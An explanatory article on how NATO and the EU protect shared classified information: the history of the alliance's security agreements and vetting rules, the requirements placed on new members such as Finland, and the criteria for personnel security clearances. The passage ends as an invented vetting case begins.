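# Protection of classified information as a condition of joining NATO and EU security cooperation

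## What secrets does a NATO member share, and why were common rules needed?

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance that twelve states of North America and western Europe founded in 1949. The European Union (EU) began as an economic community and started handling military secrets in about 2000. Members of each exchange classified information, which a government or organisation has formally marked as needing protection from unauthorised disclosure. A state that wants to join NATO, or to receive secrets from the EU, must first show that it can protect classified information. It needs a national authority responsible for security, a system for vetting the people who will read the information, and a binding agreement on how to handle it.

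These conditions exist because any ally that receives a secret can leak it, and a leak harms everyone who shared it. Suppose twelve allies hold the same war plan. In a given year, eleven of them each have a 1 percent chance of leaking it, and the twelfth has a 20 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 28 percent. It would still be 20 percent if the eleven careful allies eliminated their own risk, but would fall to about 11 percent if the twelfth met their current standard. The careful allies therefore gain more from improving the weakest member's security than from improving their own.

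The same arithmetic applies to anything that several states share and that a thief needs to copy only once. The last sections discuss one example, model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model.

NATO's *Security Documents, 1952-1958* (1994), a guide to the committee papers of those years, records many secrets less obvious than war plans and ciphers: the layout of the alliance's fuel pipelines, specifications for firms bidding on military contracts, patent applications with a defence use, and the private discussions of the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body. In May 1954 the United States pointed out that published trade statistics revealed shipments of military goods. Most members already withheld some figures, but the Americans judged this ineffective because each member did so in its own way. Without common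 rules, a shipment that the exporter left out of its tables could still appear in the importer's.

Intelligence was an exception. For decades, political distrust, as well as differing languages and interests, kept national services from sharing it with the alliance as a whole, according to the NATO Defense College, the alliance's staff school. NATO appointed its first Assistant Secretary General for Intelligence and Security only in October 2016.

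### Four levels and a few rules

NATO sorts its secrets into four levels by the harm that disclosure would do. The table lists the levels and their storage rules. *Security Within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (Petrignani, 1980) gives these rules in amendments that Petrignani submitted to the Council as acting Secretary General.

| Level | Harm from disclosure | Clearance needed | Storage under the 1980 rules |
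|---|---|---|---|
| COSMIC TOP SECRET | Exceptionally grave damage to NATO | Yes, plus an entry on a registry's list of names | The strongest class of approved container, inside a security area |
| NATO SECRET | Grave damage | Yes | A second class of approved container, inside a security area |
| NATO CONFIDENTIAL | Damage | Yes | As for NATO SECRET |
| NATO RESTRICTED | Some disadvantage to NATO's interests or effectiveness | No | Suitable office furniture |

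A personnel security clearance is a formal finding by a state that a person may have access to secrets up to a stated level. Under the 1970s edition of NATO's rulebook, *Security Within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, each member clears its own nationals and sends a certificate to whichever NATO office is to employ them. The other members do not repeat the investigation, so every ally relies on vetting that it did not do. A government that learns something damaging about another member's citizen can pass the information on, but it cannot withdraw the clearance.

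Under the need-to-know rule, a person with clearance may see classified information only if they also need it for their work. Without that need, neither rank, appointment nor clearance is enough under the rulebook. In the arithmetic above, need-to-know limits the number of holders, while clearance reduces the risk from each one.

Originator control is the rule that whoever created a piece of information decides who else may receive it. NATO applies the rule less strictly within the alliance, where a paper that one member contributes may circulate to people who need it without anyone asking the originator. But the information remains the originator's property, and another member may not decide on its own to give it to a non-NATO state.

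Each NATO member has a National Security Authority, which is responsible for protecting NATO secrets in that country. The members are also bound by a security agreement that sets out how they will protect the classified information they exchange. Neither existed when the wartime allies began to plan the defence of western Europe, and the first attempts to do without them went badly.

### British doubts about France

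France worried British planners more than any other ally. No defence of the continent made sense without it, and from 1949 it sat with the United States and Britain on the Standing Group, the military body in Washington that ran NATO's planning. But the French Communist Party had won more votes than any other party in the November 1946 election. Communist ministers sat in the government until May 1947, and one of them, François Billoux, was defence minister for the last few months.

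In February 1948 the Joint Intelligence Committee, where the Foreign Office and the intelligence chiefs of the British armed services drew up common assessments, advised the Chiefs of Staff on how far they could trust French security. Under its terms for staff talks, French officers could receive British plans for the defence of western Europe only for their personal use, and could tell their immediate superiors about them only by word of mouth. Someone also had to guarantee that none of these people were Communists or fellow travellers. The committee wanted copies of its findings to go to the Americans and to the Chiefs of Staff of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa.

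Read literally, the last of those terms was almost impossible to meet, because only the French state could investigate French officers, and the British doubted its ability to do so. An ally in that position can refuse to share, share and hope the secrets stay safe, or agree with the other side on a vetting standard that each can check. NATO took several years to settle on the third option.

Britain took a similar but milder approach to its smaller neighbours, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. In a parallel paper on the three countries, dated 27 February 1948, Hayter, Parry and colleagues (1948) asked the Chiefs of Staff to stress that "on no account" must classified information reach a third party without British permission. This requirement is called originator control, and Britain set it for the three countries about two years before it became a rule of the alliance.

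Britain still did not trust some of its allies with secrets after the North Atlantic Treaty was signed. In June 1950, fourteen months after the signing, the Standing Group was preparing a general intelligence appreciation for NATO's regional planning groups, and London objected to how much detail it held. A draft telegram from the Ministry of Defence (1950) to the British mission in Washington explained that not every country needed that much detail, and that France was not the only insecure country. A few weeks later the Joint Intelligence Committee's *Brief for Discussions on the Security of a Certain Country* (1950), which names France in its opening paragraph, carried the question towards ministers. This distrust was bad for military planning, because regional planners plan less well when they are given less detail.

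The British assessments of France mixed evidence with national stereotype. The presence of communist ministers in Paris was relevant evidence, but ideas about the French character could not be used to identify which office leaked or how to stop it. These stereotypes also drew attention away from Britain's own security failures. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British atomic programme, confessed in January 1950 that he had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. In May 1951 the British diplomats Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, both Soviet agents, fled the country. Maclean had handled atomic business at the embassy in Washington.

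### METRIC, COSMIC and the agreement of 1950

The first practical solution was to circulate the most sensitive papers through a closed channel. Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Brussels Treaty in March 1948, and their joint defence organisation used the code word METRIC for its channel. NATO used the code word COSMIC for its own.

By the 1970s, each state in the COSMIC system kept a central registry with sub-registries beneath it. Each registry listed its authorised readers. Before seeing any papers, each reader was briefed on the rules and the legal consequences of a leak, and signed a certificate confirming this. Readers signed another certificate when they left the post. Anyone who wanted an extra copy normally had to ask the originator. If a registry made the copy, its control officer had to authorise and number it. Such a system cannot stop a determined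 spy who is on the list, but it keeps the list short and lets investigators find out afterwards who held a paper.

On 1 December 1949 the Standing Group proposed a security system with a security agreement attached, and the Council approved it on 6 January 1950. The chiefs of staff of all the member states except Iceland, which had none, signed the agreement. According to NATO, the signatories promised to keep whatever classification another party had given its information, to safeguard it, and not to disclose it to other nations without the originator's consent. They also promised to use it only for military production and to prevent any loss of patent rights. Those last two promises were made because the allies were commercial competitors, and had little to do with the Soviet Union. A government that shared a design wanted to be sure that a rival would not turn it into a competing product.

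The members could not tell from a promise alone whether the others could keep it, and within two years they were rewriting the procedures. A revised system took effect on 8 April 1952. The members then agreed on two bodies to oversee it. The Security Committee, with a seat for every member, was to advise the Council on policy. The Security Bureau, a small staff under the International Secretariat, was to examine how the system worked in practice. The committee first met on 10 March 1953. Its first permanent chairman, who also headed the Bureau, was J. Brunet, an assistant commissioner of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Choosing a Canadian was probably tactful, because it put none of the three Standing Group powers in charge of inspecting the others.

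Those three powers had meanwhile begun to examine one another. American, British and French officials agreed on common principles and standards of security in a report of 4 June 1951. In the autumn of 1952 they met again, in Washington, London and Paris in turn. Each government described how it vetted people and protected documents, in its ministries and in related industries, and what it had done since June 1951 to meet the agreed standards. The new round's mandate also covered civilian offices and industrial sites that officials had not visited in the first round. In 1948 a British committee had passed judgment on France from London, but now all three countries had to meet the same standards, and French officials heard the British and Americans explain their own security measures.

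### Why Britain accepted positive vetting

Burgess and Maclean disappeared ten days before the date of that first three-power report. Their flight weakened Britain's position in an argument about vetting that had gone on since NATO was founded.

Positive vetting means actively investigating a person's background before granting clearance, rather than only checking existing records. The Truman administration introduced such investigations in its 1947 loyalty programme and wanted its allies to do the same. Many British officials found the American methods harsh and distasteful, and doubted that they worked. They preferred to check names against existing files, which became known as negative vetting, and to rely on heavy criminal penalties for anyone who leaked. Because the two governments disagreed, NATO's earliest rules did not include positive vetting.

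A records check finds only people who already have a record. This is a serious weakness when the adversary recruits people without one, or tells its recruits to drop their open political ties. After the Fuchs case, the Attlee government began moving towards more intrusive inquiries for people in atomic work, partly to show Washington that it took the problem seriously. The flight of the two diplomats made the old position even harder to defend. The Americans also made clear that Britain would have to adopt positive vetting if it expected to receive information about the development and deployment of nuclear weapons.

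Britain gave way with a one-page document, catalogued as the Ministry of Technology's *Press statement, released 8/1/52* (1952), which announced a procedure for ensuring the reliability of staff on exceptionally secret work, especially work with access to atomic secrets. Investigators would now look for character flaws and habits that might expose a person to pressure. The government later conceded that this was foreign to British tradition, but argued that state security had to come before individual rights.

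Not everyone in Parliament agreed. In a Commons debate, one member said that after five years of removing suspected civil servants from secret posts, some had lost their jobs and others had moved elsewhere, yet nobody had produced evidence that any of them had done wrong in their official duties (Hansard, 1953). The government had nonetheless intensified the procedure. His objection is stronger as a complaint about fairness than as an argument against vetting. Vetting is meant to act before any wrong is done, but this meant that people were losing careers over what they might do.

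In the Foreign Office, at least, positive vetting led to few transfers. Hansard (1955) records a minister's answer that four established officers of the Foreign Service had moved to less important work under positive vetting since the beginning of 1952. Four cases in nearly four years could equally mean that the service had few security risks or that vetting missed most of them. The figure also excludes people who never applied for a sensitive post because they knew what the inquiry would find.

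The British case matters to the history of entry conditions because even a leading NATO member had to change how it treated its own civil servants before a more powerful ally would share the information Britain most wanted. Britain was a founding member, a nuclear power from October 1952 and one of the three states on the Standing Group.

### The rules of 1955

Atomic information also prompted the next change in the rules. By the winter of 1954 to 1955, NATO had a draft agreement for cooperation on atomic information, but it was on hold until security rules were tightened. Under pressure to act quickly, the Security Committee spent the last week of January 1955 thoroughly revising the rules. The Council adopted the revised version, C-M(55)15(Final), on 2 March, and it took effect on 2 April. With amendments, it remained the alliance's security policy until the present one replaced it in 2002.

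The new policy consisted of the 1950 agreement, detailed procedures for handling NATO papers, and a new set of "basic principles and minimum standards". These standards also covered how each member state protected its own secrets, in every part of its government. A reasonable argument for this breadth is that a spy in a finance ministry or a telephone service can also get at defence secrets, and that a government careless with its own papers is unlikely to be careful with those of others. However, several members noticed that this argument set no obvious limit on what the rules could cover.

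Denmark thought NATO was overreaching by setting rules for information that was not NATO's. Italy warned of difficulties under its constitution. Canada feared that the Security Bureau would acquire an improper role in shaping national policy. Norway wanted to abolish RESTRICTED, the lowest classification level, because it thought the definition and handling rules were so vague that they caused confusion and added nothing to security. Most of the others disagreed, and Norway withdrew the proposal for the sake of unity but reserved the right to bring it back.

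The objectors won few concessions, and the policy stayed as broad as before. The Council recorded that the Bureau had no executive or other authority within national systems, which partly met the Canadian worry. It also agreed to reserve the COSMIC marking for TOP SECRET papers. Until then the marking had also been used for SECRET, CONFIDENTIAL and even RESTRICTED papers, so the closed channel had been carrying papers of the lowest grade. When Denmark revived the Norwegian idea in the winter of 1957 to 1958, most members again opposed it, and they also opposed a plan to downgrade TOP SECRET papers automatically after three years. Norway and Denmark seem to have had the better argument on the Norwegian idea, because a vague lowest category tends to increase the number of classified documents, and the committee was by then treating the quantity held in national registries as a danger in itself.

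American military planners led the drafting of the policy, and its test for individuals reflects attitudes in Washington in 1954, when the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his clearance. A person had to be of "unquestioned loyalty", with habits and associates that cast no doubt on their trustworthiness. Reasonable doubt was enough to remove someone. This wording was still in the pages that Petrignani submitted in 1980, although the same amendments replaced "Communist countries" throughout with "countries with special security risks", partly because some members wanted the change and partly so that more countries could be added to the list.

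The Bureau had no power to give orders, so it had to work through inspection. From October 1956 it planned to visit the main registries across the NATO area about every two years, while national authorities inspected the secondary ones and reported to it. The members had more power over one another than the Bureau had over any of them. In May 1958 France, a founding member, asked to open a COSMIC registry in its Moscow embassy, but the Security Committee thought it undesirable to send NATO documents behind the Iron Curtain at all. France reduced the request to papers graded SECRET and below, and still could not get agreement. The committee then asked the delegations what NATO papers their governments were sending to ambassadors in the Soviet bloc and how they protected them. In October it accepted the case for sending selected papers there with extra precautions, but the report to the Council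 was not ready until February 1959.

France had helped write the rules, so it could at least argue its case as one of their authors. The states that joined later signed the same security agreement that the founders had drawn up in 1950, Greece and Turkey in 1951 and West Germany in 1955.

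## What must a new NATO member put in place, and who checks it?

Between West Germany's accession and the end of the Cold War, NATO admitted only Spain, in 1982. In the 1990s about a dozen governments in central and eastern Europe asked to join. Most of these countries had belonged to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact or to the Soviet Union itself, and their ministries still employed people who had spent their careers working against NATO. The existing members had to decide what such states must do before seeing NATO's classified documents.

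### The road to an invitation

In its *Study on NATO Enlargement*, NATO (1995) said that new members would have to apply its security rules and procedures. Because they would also take part in exchanging intelligence, which depends on mutual trust, they had to be able to protect NATO information to the alliance's own standards. However, the study contained "no fixed or rigid list of criteria" for an invitation. Existing members would decide each case by consensus. A critical factor would be whether a state was willing and able to keep its commitments, "not only on paper but in practice".

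The lack of a published list of requirements suited the members. Under the consensus rule, any member can refuse a candidate for a reason it cannot discuss in public, such as a report that the candidate's intelligence service still has ties to Moscow. Such a refusal would be harder to defend if the candidate had met every item on a published list. But without a list, candidates could not tell how good their security had to be.

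NATO's *Membership Action Plan (MAP)* (1999) gave candidates a little more guidance. It set out a programme of advice and yearly reviews for states that hoped to join, with chapters on politics and economics, defence, resources, security and law. The security chapter states its requirement in one sentence, which says that "upon accession" candidates should have "sufficient safeguards and procedures" to protect the most sensitive information, as laid down in NATO's security policy. The defence chapter, by comparison, lists seven expectations and ten ways of helping candidates to meet them. On security, NATO offered courses on request in personnel, physical, document, industrial and computer security, and its Security Committee could meet candidates whenever it thought this useful.

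The sentence is short because the substance is in the security policy it refers to. But the plan does not define "sufficient", and the requirement applies only from the day of entry. The plan also did not make the requirement a formal test. Each candidate wrote an annual programme of reforms, and NATO reported back on the candidate's progress, but the candidate decided whether to act on the advice. NATO also stated that the plan could not be considered a list of criteria for membership.

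The wording of the legal chapter grows weaker down the list of treaties. New members "will accede" to the North Atlantic Treaty and "should accede" to two agreements on the status of troops and military headquarters. NATO only expected them to accede to the Agreement for the Security of Information, under which members protect one another's secrets. It mentioned the agreement on atomic information last, and only for states that might one day want access to such material.

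A state that receives an invitation then holds accession talks with NATO staff in Brussels. The seven states that NATO invited in 2002 each followed their talks with a timetable for completing reforms, and NATO let some of this work continue after they had joined. Finland, which had never taken part in the Membership Action Plan, finished its talks in a single day, 4 July 2022. The talks covered the same five areas as the plan's chapters. The Finnish Government's draft bill *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle tietoturvallisuudesta Pohjois-Atlantin sopimuksen osapuolten välillä tehdyn sopimuksen ja turvallisuussääntöjen* (2023) records that Finland agreed to join six further agreements within twelve months of depositing its instrument of accession to the North Atlantic Treaty. Four of the six deal with secrets: classified information in general, atomic information, technical information for defence,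 and inventions awaiting a patent. The 1999 plan had only expected states to take this step, whereas Finland committed to a deadline, though one that still fell after its entry.

### The Agreement for the Security of Information

NATO's members concluded the agreement in Brussels on 6 March 1997, and it took effect on 16 August 1998. It replaced the security agreement that the Council had approved on 19 April 1952 and later included in the 1955 rules. The new agreement is a treaty that each state must ratify or otherwise approve, and all NATO members are now parties to it. It has only nine articles and three short annexes. The Swedish foreign ministry (Utrikesdepartementet) reproduces the full English text in *Avtal mellan parterna i nordatlantiska fördraget om informationssäkerhet* (2024).

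Article 1 contains the main obligations. The parties must protect classified information that NATO produces, that a member submits to NATO, or that one member gives another in support of a NATO programme, project or contract. They must keep its classification level and "make every effort" to safeguard it accordingly. They may use it only for the purposes of the North Atlantic Treaty, and may not disclose it outside NATO without the originator's consent. Article 1 does not cover classified information that two members exchange for their own purposes. Article 5 leaves them free to make separate agreements for that, and many have.

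Article 2 requires each party to establish a National Security Authority and apply standards that give classified information "a common degree of protection". The standards themselves are in NATO's security policy, which the Council can revise without amending the treaty.

Article 3 requires each party to ensure that its own nationals hold a suitable clearance before they take up duties that may give them access to information at CONFIDENTIAL or above. The clearance procedure must determine whether a person is loyal and trustworthy enough to have access without posing an unacceptable risk. Parties must also cooperate on each other's clearance inquiries when asked, for example about years that an applicant spent abroad.

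Article 7 opens the agreement to "any new Party to the North Atlantic Treaty". The agreement takes effect for that state thirty days after it deposits its instrument of accession in Washington. A candidate is not yet a party to the treaty, so it cannot join the agreement early. The agreement therefore binds a state only once it is already an ally, with a seat in the Council and a voice in every decision.

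Under Article 9, a party can leave the agreement with a year's notice. It remains bound by obligations it has already contracted, which most naturally means that it must keep protecting the secrets it has received. The article does not require a state that leaves the agreement to leave NATO as well. The nine articles contain no penalty for a breach, no procedure for suspending a party, and no right to inspect. Inspections are carried out under the security policy instead.

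### What can NATO demand before entry?

Since the agreement cannot bind a candidate, the alliance has to rely on other means until the day of entry. The most powerful is the vote, because every member must agree to the invitation and then ratify the accession, which gives each two chances to object. But a veto is a drastic response to poor document security. A government that wants a neighbour in the alliance for strategic reasons is unlikely to keep it out over the state of its document registries, and may well expect the problems to be easier to fix after entry.

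A partner agreement is more precise. Under the Partnership for Peace, a programme of military cooperation that NATO opened to non-members in 1994, partner states signed their own security agreements with the alliance. Such an agreement binds a state long before it applies for membership, and NATO can enforce it by withholding classified information until it is satisfied with the state's security. A candidate that wants to take part in planning, exercises or operations therefore has a reason to improve its security years before NATO discusses inviting it to join.

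Access to classified information becomes more valuable as a state nears membership. It becomes an invitee once the members have signed its accession protocol, and can then attend many of the alliance's meetings without a vote. To prepare properly for membership, an invitee must be able to protect the papers for those meetings. Finland was an invitee for nine months, from 5 July 2022 to 4 April 2023, according to the Finnish foreign service's Finland Abroad page *Finland's membership in NATO*.

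NATO has less leverage over a country once it has joined, because the allies cannot withdraw their approval of its admission. NATO can still remind the new member of what it promised in the accession talks, and individual allies can be careful about what information they send it.

### The duties of a National Security Authority

NATO's current security policy, C-M(2002)49-REV1, dates from 20 November 2020. The Finnish Government's *Valtioneuvoston asetus tietoturvallisuudesta Pohjois-Atlantin sopimuksen osapuolten välillä tehdystä sopimuksesta ja turvallisuussäännöistä* (2023), published in Finland's treaty series, prints it in English and Finnish. The policy replaced the 2002 version, which NATO had corrected twelve times. The revision rewrote the basic principles and the rules on personnel, buildings and documents, and added a separate part on states and organisations outside NATO. No later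 revision appears to be public. In April 2024 Estonia's security authority was still finishing a translation of one of the policy's supporting directives, by NATO (2020).

The policy makes the National Security Authority the main point of contact for NATO on security and gives it five duties:

- It answers for the security of NATO classified information in all national bodies, military and civil, at home and abroad.
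- It ensures that inspectors periodically examine every national organisation that holds such information. Where an organisation holds COSMIC TOP SECRET or atomic material, they must do so at least every 24 months, unless NATO's own inspectors have been there in that time.
- It ensures that all nationals who need access at NATO CONFIDENTIAL or above have a personnel security clearance.
- It ensures that plans exist to keep NATO information out of hostile hands in an emergency.
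- It authorises the opening and closing of the country's central COSMIC registries and notifies NATO.

The first duty is the hardest for a new member to meet, because it applies across ministries. A defence ministry may already run a competent security office, but NATO papers also go to the foreign ministry, the prime minister's office, embassies and the intelligence services. The National Security Authority must be able to inspect all of these and identify failings. It can't do this if ministers can ignore it, even if it looks adequate on an organisation chart, so the 1995 study was right to insist on working practice as well as formal arrangements. A separate office, the Designated Security Authority, may deal with companies that work on classified contracts, though in some countries the National Security Authority does this as well.

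The 24-month rule is the only fixed interval on the list. Organisations that hold nothing above NATO SECRET need only "periodic and appropriate" inspections. The policy also leaves most inspections to the state whose security is in question. This is sensible because national inspectors know the language and the buildings and have legal powers. But a weak national authority inspects itself poorly, and foreign allies have no independent way to tell.

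A new member can build the central registry faster than any other part of the system. But the registry's records help to trace a leak only if every COSMIC paper enters the country through it, so officials must stop carrying papers home from Brussels themselves.

Securing buildings takes more money and time. Papers classified NATO CONFIDENTIAL or above must be kept in one of two kinds of security area. In a Class I area, entering gives a person access to classified information, as in an operations room with maps on the walls, so everyone who enters needs the right clearance. In a Class II area, staff control access to the papers inside, for instance by locking them away, and can escort visitors who have no clearance. A ministry in an old building may have to move walls, doors and whole departments to create either kind of area.

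Computer systems need formal approval, called accreditation, before they handle classified NATO information. An authority checks each system against the security requirements and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Military Committee, NATO's highest military body, must approve any encryption equipment that the alliance pays for. The 2020 revision of the policy did not change the rules on computers or companies, so those rules are older than the policy's date suggests.

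Member states can also choose whether to follow NATO's standard process for managing security risks, which weighs threats against weaknesses and selects protections accordingly. NATO's own bodies must follow it, but no one may use risk management as an excuse for ignoring NATO's security policy.

### Atomic information

A state that has done all this still needs a separate agreement for access to atomic information, which NATO marks ATOMAL. The members made the first such agreement in June 1955 and replaced it in June 1964 with the present one, which took effect on 12 March 1965. Under it, the United States shares nuclear information that the allies need for collective defence and for preparing against a possible nuclear attack, as the Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle ydinpuolustustietoja koskevasta yhteistyöstä Pohjois-Atlantin sopimuksen osapuolten välillä tehdyn sopimuksen*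 (2024) explains.

The United States controls a new member's access to American atomic information. The agreement on sharing it takes effect for a new member on the day that state notifies Washington that it accepts the terms. But the United States cannot apply the agreement to that state until Congress approves this under the Atomic Energy Act, even though all the allies have already admitted the state to NATO. Atomic secrets gave Washington influence over British vetting in the 1950s, and it has evidently kept that kind of influence over every state that has joined since.

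Further restrictions apply to American nuclear strike plans, which have their own NATO procedures, and to signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications. National rules and a special NATO policy, often stricter than the general policy, govern signals intelligence. Access to information has always been tiered, and a new member gains access one tier at a time. The 1995 study ruled out any "second tier" of members, and all members do have equal votes and defence guarantees.

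### Inspections of members and surveys of partners

The NATO Office of Security, part of the alliance's International Staff, coordinates security across NATO. Like its predecessor, the Security Bureau of the 1950s, it has no authority to give orders inside a member state. It carries out two kinds of checks, which are easy to confuse because in both, a team of specialists visits a country's registries.

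The Office surveys states and organisations outside NATO that have signed a security agreement with the alliance. The first survey, for certification, establishes whether the partner can protect the information NATO intends to send. The Office then returns periodically to check whether the partner still complies. NATO is free to withhold all information from a partner that fails, so the partner has little leverage.

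The Office periodically inspects the systems that members, NATO's civilian bodies and its two strategic commands use to protect classified information. The policy sets no interval for these inspections and does not link them to any certificate that a member could lose. If the Office and a national authority disagree about the rules, the matter goes to the Security Committee. Every member has a seat there, so the state under criticism takes part in discussing its own case, and the alliance works by consensus.

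The Office's listed duties include no special survey for a partner about to become a member. A candidate with a security agreement undergoes the same surveys as any other partner, then comes under the less strict rules for members after it joins. The strictest check therefore comes while the state still receives limited material, and the consequences of a bad report become less clear once it has a claim to nearly all material.

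Inspections probably put pressure on members through the risk of embarrassment, particularly on a new member that wants to prove itself. The Office reports on the state of security to the Security Committee, the Secretary General and the chair of the Military Committee, and governments do not want their allies to hear that their registries are badly run. The pressure works less well on a government that does not care what its allies think. Members may join the Office's inspections of most NATO bodies, as observers or as part of the team, but the policy does not give them that option when the Office inspects another member. The American, British and French officials who toured one another's ministries in 1952 had a closer view than most allies can now expect.

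NATO has disclosed the policy but does not publish the results of surveys or inspections, so outsiders cannot tell how many partners failed at the first attempt, which faults are common, or how long members take to correct them. There is a decent argument for this secrecy, since a hostile intelligence service could use a list of uncorrected weaknesses. The argument is weaker for withholding old results or totals that name no country.

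There is also no known public case in which NATO refused or postponed a candidate expressly because it could not protect secrets. The publicly known delays had other causes. Greece blocked the invitation to what is now North Macedonia in 2008 over the country's name, and Turkey held up Finland and Sweden mainly over their treatment of Kurdish groups. The lack of a public case is weak evidence about how the requirement works, because it could mean either that every candidate met the requirement or that nobody enforced it. If several members had doubted a candidate's security, they could have delayed the invitation quietly and cited some other reason, or none. The requirement may have worked mostly by making candidates reform before the question came to a vote.

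### Finland's path, 1994 to 2024

Finland's accession shows how the steps fit together when they go smoothly. Finland had a stable administration and a long partnership with NATO, so it was close to the easiest case the alliance could have had. The Finnish Government's 2023 draft bill lists most of the dates below.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 September 1994 | Finland signs a security agreement with NATO as a partner |
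| 2004 | Parliament passes a general act on international information security obligations |
| 3 July 2012 | Finland and NATO sign a more detailed administrative arrangement |
| 1 February 2013 | The 1994 agreement and the 2012 arrangement gain the force of law |
| 4 July 2022 | Accession talks take place in Brussels |
| 4 April 2023 | Finland joins NATO |
| 23 August 2023 | The Agreement for the Security of Information takes effect for Finland |
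| 14 March 2024 | Finland signs the ATOMAL agreement |

In 1994 Finland promised to classify and protect what it received from NATO under the Partnership for Peace, and to vet the people who would see it. Nine days before the signing, the foreign ministry made itself the responsible authority, with the tasks of a National Security Authority and a central registry. Because Finnish representatives would be spending more time in NATO's buildings, Finland also signed a code of conduct promising not to use the premises for improper activities, which presumably meant spying.

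The Finnish government treated the 1994 agreement as an administrative document on practical cooperation and did not take it to parliament. This was quick, but it gave the agreement a weak legal basis. The act of 2004 provided a stronger one for foreign secrets in general. It applies to classified material that reaches Finland under an international obligation, and the state or organisation that supplied the material keeps control of it. The act also provides for clearance certificates for people and companies. In 2012 Finland and NATO negotiated the administrative arrangement, which covers marking, protection, access and inspections, to bring the old agreement into line with the act and with NATO's newer rules. These commitments gained the force of Finnish law more than eighteen years after the 1994 agreement was signed.

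NATO's requirements conflicted with Finnish law mainly over openness. Under Finland's constitution, documents that an authority holds are public unless a law restricts them for a compelling reason, and officials often have to consider what harm disclosure would do before they refuse a request. NATO has no such presumption of openness. The act of 2004 requires officials to keep classified NATO documents secret without weighing the harm, unless the relevant agreement or rules allow otherwise. NATO also wants only people with a need-to-know to see documents marked NATO UNCLASSIFIED, which is below the classified levels, but Finnish officials judge each request for one under the ordinary law on openness, as the Finnish Government notes in its bill on ATOMAL.

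Membership required little new legislation because so much was already in place. A working group from three ministries, the security service and the communications agency met eleven times between December 2022 and March 2023 and concluded that the 2004 act needed no amendment. Parliament approved the Agreement for the Security of Information, together with the 2020 edition of NATO's policy, on 20 June 2023. Finland deposited its instrument of accession on 24 July, and the agreement took effect thirty days later.

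Finland came under the agreement meant to govern allies' classified information 141 days after joining NATO. Sweden joined on 7 March 2024. According to Utrikesdepartementet, it deposited its instrument on 3 July and came under the agreement on 2 August, 148 days after joining. During those months, neither country had any obligations to its allies under the agreement. Finland was still covered by its old partner agreement, which the government planned to terminate only when the new one took effect. A new member without a working partner agreement would have had no such cover.

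Finland took longer to meet the requirements for atomic information. It had promised to join the ATOMAL agreement within the same twelve months, by 4 April 2024, but set up a working group only in November 2023 and signed three weeks before the deadline. In June 2024, more than two months after the deadline, the cabinet approved the acts needed for accession, according to *Finland joins NATO treaty on sharing nuclear information*, by TASS, the Russian state news agency, which cited the Finnish government's website. The United States could not apply the agreement to Finland until Congress gave its own approval.

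## How is a person cleared to see NATO secrets, and who is exempt?

NATO members accept one another's personnel security clearances without repeating the investigation. NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020) sets the rules for granting clearances. It supports the alliance's security policy and binds every member.

The 1955 rules required unquestioned loyalty and allowed cases to be decided on reasonable doubt. The current wording is softer, requiring "an agreed standard of confidence" in a person's loyalty, trustworthiness and reliability.

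### From the post to the certificate

Managers decide which posts need a security clearance and at what level, because they usually know the work best. They review that decision when the clearance comes up for renewal or someone new takes the post. The candidate fills in a security questionnaire and, as far as national law allows, must know about the investigation and consent to it.

For NATO CONFIDENTIAL and NATO SECRET clearances, investigators verify the candidate's identity, birth details, and past and present nationality. They also check national security, criminal and police records. Their inquiries must cover at least the last five years, or the time since the candidate turned 18 if that is shorter. This process is fairly close to the negative vetting that Britain preferred in the late 1940s.

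Clearance for COSMIC TOP SECRET is more like positive vetting, with investigators also looking into the candidate's finances, education, jobs and military service. They interview the candidate, especially if the first inquiries turned up something adverse, and talk to people who can give an unbiased account of the candidate's life and character. The inquiries must go back ten years, or seven if the authority holds these interviews. The directive requires interviews at this level, but the ten-year alternative suggests that NATO accepts some investigations without them. If investigators cannot cover part of a candidate's life, they must make up for the gap, for example by asking a country where the candidate once lived to check its records.

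The authority then decides whether to grant the clearance, which lasts at most ten years for CONFIDENTIAL and SECRET and seven for COSMIC TOP SECRET. A person can therefore see NATO SECRET papers for ten years based on an inquiry that covered only five years.

When the official takes a job at NATO or attends a classified meeting there, the home authority confirms the clearance, usually on a one-page form. The form lists the person's name, birth details and nationality, and the clearance's level and expiry date. It has a line for remarks but no field for what the investigators found, so other allies learn that the home state was satisfied but can't tell whether the decision was close.

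Even with a clearance, the official needs a security briefing, a signed acknowledgement of their duties and a need-to-know before seeing any papers.

### Fourteen criteria

The directive lists fourteen things for the authority to assess. The table sorts them into seven groups.

| Group | What the authority looks for |
|---|---|
| Hostile acts and associations (4 criteria) | Spying, terrorism, sabotage, treason or sedition; links to spies, terrorists or threatening foreign services; membership or support of groups that seek to overthrow a NATO government |
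| Dishonesty and carelessness (3) | Lies or omissions in the questionnaire or interview; dishonest, disloyal or indiscreet behaviour; serious or repeated breaches of security rules |
| Crime (1) | A conviction, or offences that suggest a criminal habit |
| Money (1) | Serious financial difficulties or unexplained wealth |
| Dependence (2) | A history of alcohol abuse; a history of drug abuse |
| Vulnerability to pressure (2) | Conduct that could expose the person to blackmail; pressure from foreign services or other hostile groups, directly or through relatives and close associates |
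| Health (1) | An illness or mental condition that may seriously impair judgement or reliability |

NATO fixes the list, but each state applies it under its own law. The directive sets no thresholds, such as how much debt is serious or how long ago a drinking problem must have ended. Two authorities could therefore both follow the rules and reach different decisions about the same person.

Under the directive, authorities should not treat every weakness as disqualifying. A person with debts, or with a spouse whom a foreign service could threaten, may still get a clearance if their loyalty, trustworthiness and reliability are otherwise beyond dispute. Authorities should consider relatives and other people with influence over the applicant where appropriate and where national law allows it. They should also pay special attention to dual nationals, particularly those with a non-NATO nationality.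 But a second nationality is not in itself a reason to refuse a clearance, provided the authority sees no conflict of loyalty.

### A former communist intelligence officer

An invented case shows how the periods and criteria work together. In 2004, a 45-year-old official in a country that has just joined NATO needs a COSMIC TOP SECRET clearance. He served in his country's communist intelligence service until 1989, when he was 30. The case applies the 2020 directive, though the edition in force in 2004 may have differed.

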